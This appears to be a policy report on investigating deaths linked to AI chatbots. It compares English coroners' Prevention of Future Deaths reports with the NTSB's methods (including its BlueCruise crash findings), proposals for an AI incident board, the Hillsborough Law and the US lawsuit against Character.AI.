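Nobody has measured how many deaths PFD reports prevent. In *Does Regulation 28 Prevent Future Deaths?*, Mitu, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) reviewed eight studies of reports on mental health and suicide. They found that the reports identified faults organisations could fix, but that nobody tracked what happened next, and they judged the effect on deaths unclear. They also found the same concerns recurring year after year. This is worrying, but it is weaker evidence that the reports don't work than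 it seems, since a report that leads one hospital to improve its record-keeping does not stop another hospital from making the same mistake.

Even when a change follows a report, it can be impossible to tell whether the report caused it. In 2018 a coroner raised a concern relevant to a drug that reverses the effects of some anticoagulants. NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments, later appraised the drug and issued guidance in May 2021. Anis and colleagues could not tell whether the coroner's report had led to this, partly because the medicines regulator's reply was not on the website. Richards told The Times that very few reports had led to meaningful change, and that the trigger was often something else, such as new leadership, heavy press coverage or a determined family.

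It is even harder to tell whether a change worked when the deaths it is meant to prevent are rare. If a hospital would normally have one death of a certain kind every five years, it would still go a decade without one by luck about one time in seven. One hospital's record therefore could not show that its new procedure worked. An evaluator would have to pool results from many places that made the same change, which would require a record of which places had made it.

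### Why a reply may change nothing

A reply can meet the legal requirements and still leave the danger where it was. Edwards, Meudell and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services*, summarise a 2023 study by Baker and colleagues of 210 replies to 214 PFD reports on mental health deaths. The replies included generic answers, references to policies the organisation already had, and attempts to pass the blame to others. (The two totals do not mean that nearly everybody replied, because one report can go to several recipients.)

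Pointing to an existing policy is a poor answer to a coroner when the policy was in place and the person died anyway. In the child suicide reports that Osian and colleagues identified using a language model, the most common concern, in 34 of 73, was that staff had not followed procedures or that the procedures were inadequate. Missing or inadequate training was a concern in 25. Anis and colleagues likewise found that existing guidance usually already covered the concerns coroners raised about anticoagulants. A chatbot company could reply that its product already directs people in crisis to a helpline, but that would not address a concern about what the chatbot did after the user ignored the helpline.

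Sometimes the recipient of a coroner's report is right that someone else is responsible for the problem. A coroner wrote to the Ministry of Justice in February 2024 after the death of Mark Pryor, and the reply was due that April. Parallel Parliament's *Mark Pryor* (2026) records a minister explaining in March 2026 that the Ministry was not responsible for health care in police custody and would shortly reply to say so. Even if the Ministry was right, its reply was almost two years late. Coroners investigating AI-linked deaths could easily have the same trouble, because one company may build the model, another may turn it into a companion app, and each may say that the other controls the safeguards.

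Defensiveness is another reason for empty replies. *More than a paper exercise* (2023), by the Independent Advisory Panel on Deaths in Custody, which advises the British government, proposed that departments and private providers put preventing deaths ahead of protecting their reputations, and tell their lawyers not to argue against a coroner issuing a report. A company would find this hard to do if the dead person's family were suing it, because admitting that its product needed fixing could help the family in court.

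Community Living's *Reducing risks of further deaths* points out that no official has the job of checking whether organisations keep their promises, so one that promises new training can forget about it once its reply is online. Victoria has the same problem. The coroners' court there publishes the promises, but it took a university survey to find out what had become of them.

### Forty warnings about the same danger

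Coroners have repeatedly warned the British government about one online danger. *Missed chances, lost lives*, published in October 2025 by the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity in memory of Molly Russell, reviews 47 PFD reports on deaths connected to a particular substance or to online forums that encourage suicide. The foundation found that 40 of the reports called for action on the substance, the forums or both. Coroners sent these 40 reports to government departments, regulators and other large public bodies 60 times, and to others 31 times. Three departments, or their predecessors, received 43 of these 60.

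By September 2025 the judiciary's website held 39 replies from the public bodies. The foundation calls this number "desperately low" but accepts that it cannot tell missing replies from slow uploading. For years, nearly all the replies about forums cited forthcoming legislation, first the Online Harms White Paper, then the Online Safety Bill and finally the Act, and many used the same template. The Act became law in 2023, and its rules on illegal content took effect about 18 months later.

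Replies about the substance described more activity. In April 2021 the health department said the government had made significant progress in limiting its availability, but the foundation found 15 more PFD reports after that date on deaths connected to it. By 2024 the department was citing 30 current measures to make suicide methods harder to obtain. In 2025 the Home Office accepted that more might be necessary, and one coroner sent it eight reports about the same gap in its guidance to sellers.

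One company's reply shows why someone should check the responses to coroners' reports. The company said in 2021 that it had banned the product worldwide two years earlier, yet other coroners' reports linked deaths in 2020 to purchases through its website. The purchases might have come before the ban, or the ban might not have worked. A follow-up letter could probably have settled this, but no coroner had the power to send one.

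The foundation is a campaigning group that wants a public inquiry into these failures, and it judged the replies itself. Further deaths after a warning do not prove that officials did nothing useful, because nobody knows how many people would otherwise have died. But the number of reports suggests that coroners will report a new hazard. The foundation counts 32 deaths linked to the substance in PFD reports, and researchers have identified at least 133 in the UK, so about a quarter appeared in reports, compared with roughly 1 per cent of opioid deaths. If coroners reported chatbot deaths as readily, the government would receive many warnings, but it could respond to all of them by promising legislation.

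### Naming, tracking and penalties

The cheapest remedy is to publish the names of organisations that don't reply. Durran reports that some overdue replies arrived after she published her first list, and the lists have become shorter since. Victoria's survey also suggests that publicity matters to some recipients. But an organisation can get its name removed by sending any reply, even a poor one. Most of the Victorian organisations spent less than A$20,000 on preparing their answers, a tiny sum for a large technology company. Quora, a question-and-answer website whose reply was due in June 2024, is the only obvious online company on the lists, and it was still listed two years later.

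INQUEST, a charity that works on deaths involving the state, wants an independent national body to collect PFD reports, record what they contain and follow up the promised action. The Molly Rose Foundation, one of 72 signatories to the campaign, wants the body to have legal powers to request information and expose continuing failures. Peter Thornton, the Chief Coroner from 2012 to 2016, has also criticised the lack of national follow-up or co-ordination.

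The Ministry of Justice told Parliament on 18 September 2026 that it does not centrally monitor action on individual coroners' reports and does not intend to write a national strategy for learning from deaths (Roberts, 2026, *Publication alone can't guarantee wider learning from student deaths*). It prefers to rely on bodies with expertise in their own fields. It gave the example of the health department, which tracks relevant reports and alerts regulators to recurring themes.

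This is reasonable where such a body exists, because a specialist in hospital safety is better placed than a central office to judge whether a hospital's new procedure will work. Roberts shows what happens where there is no such body. England's university regulator says it has no role in investigating individual student suicides, so it is unclear who should look for patterns among them. There is a similar gap for private conversations with chatbots, because Ofcom regulates only some of the services involved. The Chief Coroner's guidance suggests national bodies that should receive copies of reports on prisons, health care and transport, but none for reports on online services.

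The forum case is harder for both sides. It counts against the government, because three departments received dozens of reports and the warnings kept coming. But officials evidently knew of the danger by 2021, when their replies described joint work across departments, so a tracking body would not have told them anything new. It would mainly have been useful for asking in public, every year, which of the promised measures had taken effect. The work would be modest. England and Wales produce about 650 reports a year, so seven caseworkers could cover them if each could follow up 100, and software like Osian and colleagues' could group similar concerns.

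The law could penalise organisations that fail to reply to a coroner's report, break the promises in their reply, or refuse to act. Fining those that don't reply would be simple and would close an odd gap in the law, but it would solve a small problem if only about 3 per cent of reports go unanswered. Fining organisations for broken promises would tempt them to promise less. Requiring them to report again after a year, with evidence, would be more useful. This would work particularly well for chatbots, because investigators could check the claims on the current product.

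### The case against binding recommendations

Making coroners' recommendations legally binding would ensure they were acted on, but coroners are badly placed to decide what organisations must do. A coroner hears detailed evidence about one death, but usually not about what a change would cost, what else the money could pay for, or whom the change might harm. Sutherland and colleagues make this point about Victoria, where only 52 of 90 responding organisations thought the recommendations they received were appropriate and half thought they would prevent deaths. Those organisations had an interest in criticising the recommendations, but they also knew their own operations.

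The present rules are loose because coroners' reports are not binding. In England a coroner does not have to hear from a recipient before sending a report, and cannot withdraw one even after realising that it rests on a mistake. The recipient's remedy is to reply explaining why it will take no action. These rules would be unfair if reports were binding, and recipients would need advance notice, a chance to call their own experts and a right of appeal. Inquests would become longer and more hostile, and coroners might write fewer reports. Two coroners can also lawfully reach opposite views on the same facts. That is tolerable when they are only raising concerns, but a national company could not obey two contradictory orders.

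A coroner's order to a chatbot company could harm some users. After a death that followed months of conversation with a chatbot, a coroner might reasonably want the company to end any conversation in which a user mentions suicide. That rule would also cut off people who were using the chatbot to work up the courage to call a helpline, and none of them would be represented at the inquest. A regulator could consult such users, ask for trials and change the rule if it did harm.

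Hill Dickinson contrasts PFD reports with aviation, nuclear energy and medicines, where organisations must take enforceable action on serious risks under outside supervision. This contrast supports having a strong regulator, but the investigator does not need the same power. The NTSB, for example, follows up its recommendations but cannot order anyone to adopt them. At present, a company responds by letter to a coroner, who may not write back. A legal duty to explain any refusal in detail to a regulator that can overrule it would put more pressure on the company.

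## What do accident investigation boards do differently?

A coroner who receives a vague reply to a warning cannot pursue the matter further. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, keeps each safety recommendation open, often for years, until the recipient acts or the board gives up. It also involves the companies whose products crashed in its investigations, and federal law bars the use of its conclusions in lawsuits over the accidents. Researchers have proposed a similar board for AI.

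### From a crash to a probable cause

Congress set up the NTSB in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation and made it fully independent in 1974, partly because an accident might expose failings in the department's own rules. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* explains that the board investigates every civil aviation accident in the country but only significant events on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so its highway investigators have to choose a small number of crashes to investigate.

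The NTSB does not investigate crime. If an accident turns out to be a criminal act, local police or the FBI take the lead, according to the board's *The Investigative Process*. An AI board with the same rule would have had to leave the Tumbler Ridge shootings to the police, even though much of the public argument is about what OpenAI did.

With only about 400 employees, the NTSB relies on what it calls the party system, in which it invites organisations with useful expertise, such as the manufacturer or operator, to supply technical staff who report to its investigators. The NTSB bars anyone in a legal job from taking part, according to its *The Party System*. Under a federal regulation that FindLaw reproduces, only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, has a right to join, and the board can expel a party that withholds information.

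The parties help gather facts and check the factual reports for errors. They can also propose findings and recommendations, which go into a public file called the docket, but they take no part in the board's analysis. Relatives of the dead have no equivalent role. A dedicated team keeps them informed, but they cannot question witnesses as they could at an English inquest.

The manufacturer therefore sees the evidence earlier and in more detail than the family does. In return, the board gets engineers who know how the product works. *Safety in the Skies*, a study for the research organisation RAND (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), recommended strengthening the party process and describing causes more broadly.

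Staff at the US National Transportation Safety Board draft a report that sets out the sequence of events and a "probable cause". In major cases the board's members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on the cause and the recommendations. They adopted 18 reports in 2025, and senior staff approved another 1,418 on their behalf. A probable cause is more specific than a finding at an English inquest that something contributed "more than minimally" to a death, because the board names what it considers the main cause and lists contributing factors separately.

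The U.S. Code bars the use of any part of a board report in a civil action for damages. This applies to the report that contains the probable cause, but litigants can use the investigators' factual reports in court. A family suing a manufacturer can therefore rely on the measurements but has to find its own expert to explain what they mean.

### What the acceptance rate measures

The NTSB can make recommendations before it finishes an investigation. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the board sent the FAA urgent recommendations in March, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately. Its final report, with 50 recommendations, came about a year after the collision.

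NTSB staff follow up each recommendation and assess every reply. They then draft a letter classifying the reply as acceptable or unacceptable and send it to the board members for approval. In 2025 staff reviewed 132 responses, held 62 meetings and made 138 follow-up calls or emails. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* says that closing a recommendation usually takes several years. If a department promised future legislation, an English coroner would have a valid reply, but the NTSB would keep its recommendation open to see what happened.

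English coroners have one advantage over the NTSB, at least on paper, because even a private company must reply to a PFD report. US federal law requires the Transportation Secretary to answer NTSB recommendations in writing within 90 days but places no such duty on manufacturers.

The NTSB has closed more than 13,000 recommendations since 1967, and in 82 per cent of those cases the recipient had carried out the recommended action. This acceptance rate measures implementation, whereas a coroner's response rate measures only whether recipients replied. The NTSB also judges for itself whether the action was taken, which is more reliable than asking recipients what they did, as the researchers in Victoria had to do.

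But the rate leaves out recommendations that are still open. Suppose the board had made 100 recommendations and closed 50, of which recipients had carried out 41. The acceptance rate would be 82 per cent even if nobody had acted on the other 50. At the end of 2025, 197 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard were open with responses that the board considered unacceptable. The road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had 62 of them, the FAA 60 and the railway regulator 38.

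The Federal Railroad Administration's record on recommendations looks very different depending on the measure used. An analysis by the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, reported in Carrier Management (2026), found that the agency had fully implemented five of the 81 recommendations it received from 2015 to 2024. The agency told Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025) that it had 102 open recommendations, some dating from 1998, and was acting or planning to act on more than 70 per cent of them. It said most of the rest were infeasible or could be dealt with under existing rules.

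Five out of 81 is a harsh measure because some of those recommendations were recent and rules take years to write, but it is still a poor result. The delay can have consequences. A train derailed on worn track on 25 September 2021, injuring 49 people, after the board had repeatedly recommended rules on replacing track and on inspectors' workloads. Persistent follow-up lets the public see that a regulator has not acted, but it cannot make the regulator act. In July 2026 the board's chairwoman said that many of the safety gaps behind the Washington collision remained (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

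### Protecting what witnesses say

The NTSB puts much of its evidence in the public docket and relies on the ban on using its conclusions in damages claims. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients, goes further and uses protected statements, meaning witness testimony to safety investigators that courts cannot use, or can use only narrowly.

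HSSIB began work in October 2023 under the Health and Care Act 2022. Its investigators can enter premises, take documents and require people to answer questions. In return, the Act forbids HSSIB to disclose most of what it gathers, and staff who do so without authority may commit a crime. HSSIB can share information to deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients. Otherwise, someone who wants the material normally has to persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh the risk that disclosure will make future witnesses less open.

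Coroners must also apply to the High Court for the material. The government's original bill would have let them demand it directly, but the House of Lords removed that provision.

The Act protects HSSIB's copy of the evidence but does not make the underlying facts secret. A family can still get medical notes from the hospital, and a coroner can call the same nurse to testify. But the family cannot check whether the nurse told HSSIB something different. Action against Medical Accidents, a charity for patients harmed by their care, objected to this kind of secrecy while Parliament was considering it, because relatives could know less about a death than the officials who investigated it.

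Supporters reply that without protection the investigators would know less too. This is plausible, particularly for junior staff who fear for their jobs, but hard to test, because nobody can compare what a witness said in confidence with what they would have said in public. Trust in the arrangement also depends on who runs it. In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended moving HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission, which can prosecute hospitals. Some witnesses may be less frank with an investigator who works for the regulator.

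After an AI-linked death, protection would be useful for statements such as a safety reviewer's account of why managers decided not to call the police. It would be harder to justify for chat logs and test results, which exist whether or not anybody feels safe to talk. HSSIB's rule would not normally keep such records from a coroner, who could get them from the original holder. If the holder were an American company, however, the investigator's copy might be the only one in England, and a coroner who could not enforce a notice in California might need the High Court's permission to see it.

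### The two BlueCruise crashes

The NTSB has already applied its method to deaths involving automation. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The board found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures contributed. It also investigated two crashes in 2024 involving a system that ordinary drivers could buy.

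Ford's BlueCruise steers, accelerates and brakes on approved highways, and drivers may take their hands off the wheel if they keep watching the road. A camera on the steering column tracks where they look. On 24 February 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at about 75 mph, and neither the driver nor the system braked or steered to avoid the crash.

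The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs the last five seconds before the crash from the camera's data. The driver looked at the road three times, for a total of at most 0.4 seconds, and looked for longer periods at the central screen, which would have shown his route to a charging station. The software classified him as attentive and gave no warning. It was set to warn drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count.

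The car's cruise control was also designed not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph. Ford was concerned that the system might mistake a sign or bridge for a car and brake suddenly in traffic. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking was switched on, but Ford told the investigators that it did not expect current systems to reach the confidence level needed to brake in such conditions.

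Eight days later another Mach-E using BlueCruise drove at 72 mph through a 45 mph roadworks zone in Philadelphia. It struck a stationary car and pushed it into a second one, and the drivers of both cars died. The Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol and had probably been using her phone.

To find out whether the camera would have noticed the phone, investigators parked an identical car at a Ford facility in Michigan. They adjusted the steering column to match the camera's view in the crash and asked a volunteer to hold a phone between his face and the road. When he looked at it, the software recorded that he was looking through the windscreen, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The test showed that the system would have let the Philadelphia driver look at her phone without a warning, but it did not prove that she was doing so.

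The board's findings show that the OECD's automated summary of the crashes was too simple. The board found that the probable cause of each crash was the driver's failure to respond to the stationary vehicle ahead, due partly to overreliance on the automation. In San Antonio, the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda also contributed, as did the Honda's position in the middle lane, where it may have stopped because its driver had been drinking. In Philadelphia, the contributing factors were the driver's speed and Ford's "inadequate integration" of its speed-limiting software with BlueCruise, which allowed her to drive that fast through roadworks.

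Ford said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KTVZ. This is compatible with the board's criticisms because they mainly concerned the design. The warning timer, the 65 mph limit and the option to exceed the speed limit by up to 20 mph all worked as Ford intended. A chatbot that keeps a distressed user talking could also be working as its maker intended, so an investigator who looked only for malfunctions would find nothing wrong.

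The investigators depended on Ford for much of their evidence. Ford was a party to both investigations, and it retrieved and decrypted the camera data with a tool that is not on sale. In San Antonio, the module that should have shown whether the sensors had detected the Honda recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power might explain this. Federal rules cover the recorder in the airbag module, which worked, but do not require carmakers to record data from driver-assistance systems.

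Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks afterwards, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. The NTSB heard about the Philadelphia crash 30 days after it happened. Carmakers must report such crashes to NHTSA, but Ford's cars did not automatically send the company direct evidence of a crash, such as an airbag deploying. The board concluded that NHTSA's database probably misses some crashes involving these systems.

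The board criticized the regulators. In 2017 it had asked the Department of Transportation and NHTSA to define what data automated systems should record and to make carmakers collect it. In 2026 it closed those recommendations, classifying the response as unacceptable. It replaced them with a new one and immediately classified the response to that one as unacceptable too. The board made six new recommendations in all: one for the department to issue guidelines on partial automation; three for NHTSA to require better recording, crash notification and driver monitoring; and two for Ford to change its driver monitoring and speed controls.

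The board adopted the report on 31 March 2026, about 25 months after the crashes. Prosecutors had charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported that the case still had no trial date. An English coroner would normally have had to suspend an inquest in those circumstances. The NTSB could publish what it had learned about BlueCruise, which other drivers were still using, without waiting for the trial.

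### Proposals for an AI investigator

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes the fullest American case for an AI board. It proposes that the law require companies to report certain incidents to an independent body, while others could report voluntarily. An independent agency would investigate the root causes of significant incidents and recommend changes. The paper draws on transport, where investigators' findings inform safety rules, and on health care, where voluntary reporting left gaps and produced data that researchers could not compare.

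A newer proposal is Michelle Sipics's framework for Utah, written for the Aspen Policy Academy, a policy training programme. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy exempts some AI companies from state rules while officials watch how their products perform. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* reports that Sipics wants officials, developers and industry experts to investigate incidents together, focusing on prevention rather than enforcement.

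No bill introduced in Congress in 2025 or 2026 appears to propose a body like the NTSB to investigate AI-linked deaths. One of the closest is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models, and companies that released a model without taking part would face heavy daily fines.

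| Proposal | What would trigger it | Powers | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET agency | A "significant" AI incident | Investigate root causes and make recommendations; companies would have to report some incidents | Feedback to developers, policymakers and the public; no set rule in the summary |
| Utah framework | Direct harm from a generative AI system's development, deployment or outputs | Joint investigation with the developer; no reported power to compel evidence | Companies in the state scheme would pledge to publish findings |
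| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Plans to release a very powerful model | Demand technical material; fine companies that do not take part | No rule for reports on deaths, since it would not investigate them |

The Utah trigger has a problem that aviation investigators avoid. The NTSB starts an investigation because an aircraft has crashed, and works out the cause later. If officials could investigate only when an AI system had caused direct harm, someone would have to settle the hardest question, what caused the death, before the investigation began. The company could argue that the user's illness caused it and that there was nothing to investigate. Dixon and Frase's word "significant" avoids this problem but doesn't make clear whether one teenager's suicide would qualify, or only a disaster affecting many people.

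Publication would also depend on which companies volunteered. Companies join Utah's scheme because they want exemptions, so officials can ask for a pledge in return. A large chatbot company that wanted no exemption would have no reason to sign. Sipics thinks openness is the best way to spread the practice and accepts that a consistent national approach is "a ways off".

### Where the comparison with transport breaks down

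Boards like the NTSB work best in a licensed industry. Pilots, airlines and aircraft designs all need approval from the FAA, which can turn a recommendation into a binding rule. An AI board would often have no regulator to send its recommendations to, or one that covered only some of the product's features. Partial driving automation is a closer comparison than aviation, because ordinary people use it without special training and no federal performance standard governs the whole system. NHTSA, which oversees it, also had the most open NTSB recommendations with unacceptable responses.

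The evidence also differs. A car crash brings the police within minutes, whereas officers who attend a death at home may never learn that the person had been talking to a chatbot. But when a chat log survives, it can be a fuller record than investigators had in either BlueCruise crash. It may contain months of timestamped messages, while Ford's camera system kept six seconds of data and one still image of the driver.

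Aviation also has a manageable number of accidents. The NTSB completed 1,436 investigation reports in 2025, nearly all of them about aircraft. The earlier estimate of about 300 suicides a week among American chatbot users, which assumes that chatbots have no effect, comes to more than 15,000 a year, or about ten times the number of reports the NTSB completed. Each case could also involve months of conversation. A board would have to choose which deaths to investigate, as the NTSB does with road crashes. It might pick cases where several deaths involved the same model version, or where a safeguard failed in an unfamiliar way.

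The hardest difference is that explaining a suicide involves examining the person's life. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the NTSB could explain the accident by finding that four bolts were missing, without knowing anything about the passengers. At Luca Cella Walker's inquest, the coroner had to hear about bullying at his school and the death of another student. A board of engineers would be poorly placed to weigh that evidence. If it had to name one probable cause, it might name the person's illness almost every time, much as the NTSB named the driver's failure in both BlueCruise crashes, and list the chatbot as a contributing factor.

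Families might also object to a public docket that contained a dead relative's private messages. Under American law, a court can generally order the release of a cockpit recording to a party to a lawsuit only if the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial. The judge must then restrict the recording's use to that case and keep it under seal if it becomes evidence. An AI board could publish the messages that explain its findings and protect the rest in the same way.

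An inquest is better for finding out how one person came to die. In England it covers every suspected suicide, including deaths that a national board would never investigate. The coroner can consider the roles of an illness, a school and a chatbot together without choosing one main cause.

A board is better than a single coroner at recognising that a death resembles earlier ones, because it has a collection of past cases. The NTSB's report on Ford's BlueCruise cites a Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, nearly eight years earlier. That car's automation had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The investigators could therefore treat Ford's weak driver monitoring as a problem that had already appeared in another carmaker's design, and ask for a standard covering all carmakers.

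A coroner and an accident investigation board could both examine the same death. The Jubilee line inquest in London drew on a specialist rail investigation, and a coroner could use an AI board's technical report in the same way. The board would establish what the system did and whether it was still doing it, and the coroner would decide how that had affected the person who died. The family would have to wait for the board to finish, however, and the NTSB aims to complete an investigation in 12 to 24 months.

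## Can an inquiry stay clear of blame while families are suing?

An inquest can avoid deciding who is liable for a death, but the coroner cannot stop the family from using what they learn in a lawsuit. Companies know this, so their lawyers often use the inquest to prepare for a trial. An AI inquiry body would have the same difficulty, because the evidence that explains a death to the relatives is usually the evidence they need to sue.

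### What an inquest gives a family

Under *The Coroners (Inquests) Rules 2013*, the coroner must tell the next of kin when and where the hearing will be within a week of setting the date. If relatives ask for a relevant document that the coroner holds, the coroner must provide it as soon as reasonably practicable, and cannot charge for it before or during the inquest. The coroner can refuse if, for example, another law forbids disclosure or the document relates to criminal proceedings. A company that is an interested person has the same right, so it can ask to see the dead person's medical notes.

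Relatives can also ask any witness relevant questions, and they do not need a lawyer to do it. The Chief Coroner's *Witnesses*, another chapter of the guidance for coroners, explains that a family can nominate anybody to ask questions for them, so a coroner who accepted only lawyers would be breaking the rules.

The hearing must be public unless national security requires otherwise. Unlike a coroner in British Columbia, an English coroner cannot close part of an inquest to protect someone's privacy. This matters for chat logs because the rules also oblige the coroner to admit any relevant document the dead person made. Under the Chief Coroner's guidance, "document" includes text messages and social media posts, so it almost certainly covers what a user typed to a chatbot. It is less clear whether the rule covers the chatbot's replies, since the dead person did not write them, but the coroner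 could admit them as ordinary evidence. To limit the intrusion, the coroner can redact documents and have only parts of them read aloud.

### When only one side has lawyers

These rights help a family less if it does not know what to ask for. A grieving parent can ask why the chatbot kept replying, but is unlikely to know that the company may hold a record of safety alerts, or that the model's standing instructions could have changed that week.

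The company's lawyers can do much of their work before the hearing. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Disclosure of documents* describes a two-stage process in which the coroner first reviews material alone to judge whether it matters, then decides what to pass to the interested persons. Anyone who objects to material being passed on can argue against it. In *disclosure in the coroners court*, the law firm DWF advises organisations that they need not disclose anything until the coroner asks for it. It also recommends considering their commercial sensitivities and, if necessary, making submissions about who else may see the documents. This is ordinary legal advice, but a family without a lawyer may not know that the argument is taking place.

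Public money rarely corrects the imbalance. Relatives can get publicly funded advice before an inquest if they pass tests of their income and savings and the merits of their case. They must apply for exceptional funding if they want the state to pay for a lawyer at the hearing. Officials grant it mainly when human rights law requires it, which in practice means deaths that may involve the state. They can also grant it if representation is likely to bring significant benefits to a wider group, for instance by exposing a dangerous practice. A family whose relative died after long conversations with a chatbot could reasonably argue that millions of other users would benefit, but would have to persuade officials of this while preparing for the inquest.

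### The Hillsborough Law in late 2026

The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law, would change much of this for deaths that involve public bodies. It is named after the 1989 disaster at Hillsborough stadium in Sheffield, in which 97 Liverpool supporters died. The police later covered up their own mistakes. A report by James Jones, the bishop who had chaired the independent panel on the disaster, found that public bodies could spend freely on lawyers at inquests while bereaved families often had no lawyer.

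The House of Commons approved the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026. Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, expected the House of Lords to follow within weeks. The Lords debated its principles on 1 September, but UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* page, last updated on 26 November, still listed it as a bill, with the latest text dated 21 October. Families therefore still depend on the old rules. Even after the bill passes, most of the new rules will need further regulations to bring them into force.

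The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) set out two main changes. Public bodies and officials would have a duty of candour, and would have to volunteer relevant information, correct errors in it and help the coroner without protecting their own position. Anyone who broke the duty in order to impede an inquest could go to prison for up to two years. Bereaved families would also get free legal representation, whatever their means, at any inquest in which a public authority is an interested person.

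Many families in chatbot cases would fall outside the second change. If the person who died had been under the care of an NHS mental health team, the trust would probably be an interested person. The family would then have a publicly funded lawyer, who could question the chatbot company as well as the trust. If the person had never sought help and the company was the only organisation involved, the old rules would apply. Families may therefore press coroners to name a public body as an interested person, even if its part in the death was small.

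The duty of candour applies to some private companies, but probably not to most chatbot providers. It covers a company that had health and safety responsibilities in connection with the incident, or that supplied a public authority under a direct contract, if the service had a significant impact on the public. The Ministry gives the example of a supplier whose defective software harms people, as in the Post Office scandal, where a faulty accounting system led to wrongful prosecutions. The duty could well cover a company that sold a chatbot to the NHS for use with patients. If someone used a chatbot at home, the duty would apply only if a coroner decided that health and safety law covers conversations with it, and no court appears to have decided that.

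Even institutions closer to the state are unsure how the duty would apply to them. In *The Hillsborough Bill*, a speech to the Lords, Alton (2026) asked ministers how it would apply to universities at inquests into students' deaths, since universities are independent but also perform public functions.

Funding for representation will not help if too few lawyers are available. The Law Society's *Hillsborough Law*, a statement from the solicitors' professional body, reports that the government expects legally aided inquest cases to rise from about 250 to 11,400 a year, and warns that very few firms do this work. The higher figure is nearly a third of the number of inquests opened in 2025. The Ministry of Justice estimates the cost at £65 million to £180 million a year. If both estimates cover the same cases, the average would be roughly £6,000 to £16,000 per case, which would not pay for many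 days in court against a large company's legal team.

The bill also requires public authorities to hire lawyers for an inquest only where this is necessary and proportionate, taking account of what the family can afford. This restriction does not apply to private companies.

### Why companies defend an inquest like a trial

A coroner's finding that a product contributed to a death does not bind a civil court, but the inquest still helps the family's lawyers, who by the end have read the documents and heard the company's witnesses answer questions on oath. English courts have allowed families who go on to win a civil claim to recover some of the costs of attending the inquest, on the ground that it helped them prepare the claim.

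The company gains nothing directly from a helpful answer, and an unguarded one could cost it millions of pounds in a later claim. Its lawyers can argue for a narrow scope, oppose wider disclosure, and try to persuade the coroner that the evidence on causation is too weak to support a finding. All of this is lawful and some of it is useful, because a coroner who hears only the family's account may get the facts wrong. But it makes the hearing longer and more hostile, which the ban on deciding liability was meant to avoid.

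### The right not to answer

Witnesses at an English inquest may refuse to answer a question if the answer would tend to incriminate them. According to the Chief Coroner, this right does not excuse anyone from attending, and the coroner can ask the police to bring in a witness who ignores a formal notice. To use the right, the witness must take the oath, listen to the question and then state that they believe the answer would tend to incriminate them. A coroner who can see that a question carries this risk must warn the witness.

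If a witness's right to refuse is considered separately for each question, the inquiry can still hear the rest of the testimony. Park Square Barristers' *The right to refuse to answer questions* describes shouts of "outrageous" at a preliminary hearing for the Hillsborough inquests, when a lawyer indicated that some police witnesses might use the right. The barristers think that considering each question carefully can respect the witness's right and still serve the family. A safety reviewer at an AI company might decline to explain why she closed a case but would still have to confirm when she had opened it.

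The right does not apply merely because an answer might help somebody to sue. This is a serious limit in chatbot cases, where staff are less likely to fear prosecution than a lawsuit against their employer or the loss of their job. An English inquest does not protect them from either of those. British Columbia's rule, which compels answers but limits their later use against the witness, should give the coroner more information. But it protects only the witness, so a family could still sue the company over what the witness reveals.

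### Lawsuits in place of inquests

American families rarely get an inquest, so lawsuits serve much of the same purpose. A lawsuit lets the family demand internal documents and question employees under oath before any trial, and an American court can compel an American company far more easily than a London coroner can. But the family must find a lawyer, who will usually work for a share of any award, and must allege that the company broke a legal duty, so it cannot sue only to find out what happened.

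The first prominent case concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that the product's design had made her son dependent on it and contributed to his death. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, and Google denied having built or run the service.

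In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. A judge deciding this kind of motion assumes the family's factual allegations are true, so the ruling was not a finding about why Sewell died. Four months later Garcia told a Senate hearing that she had not been allowed to see her son's last messages because the company claimed they were confidential trade secrets. In England she could have asked the coroner for them, if the coroner had obtained them.

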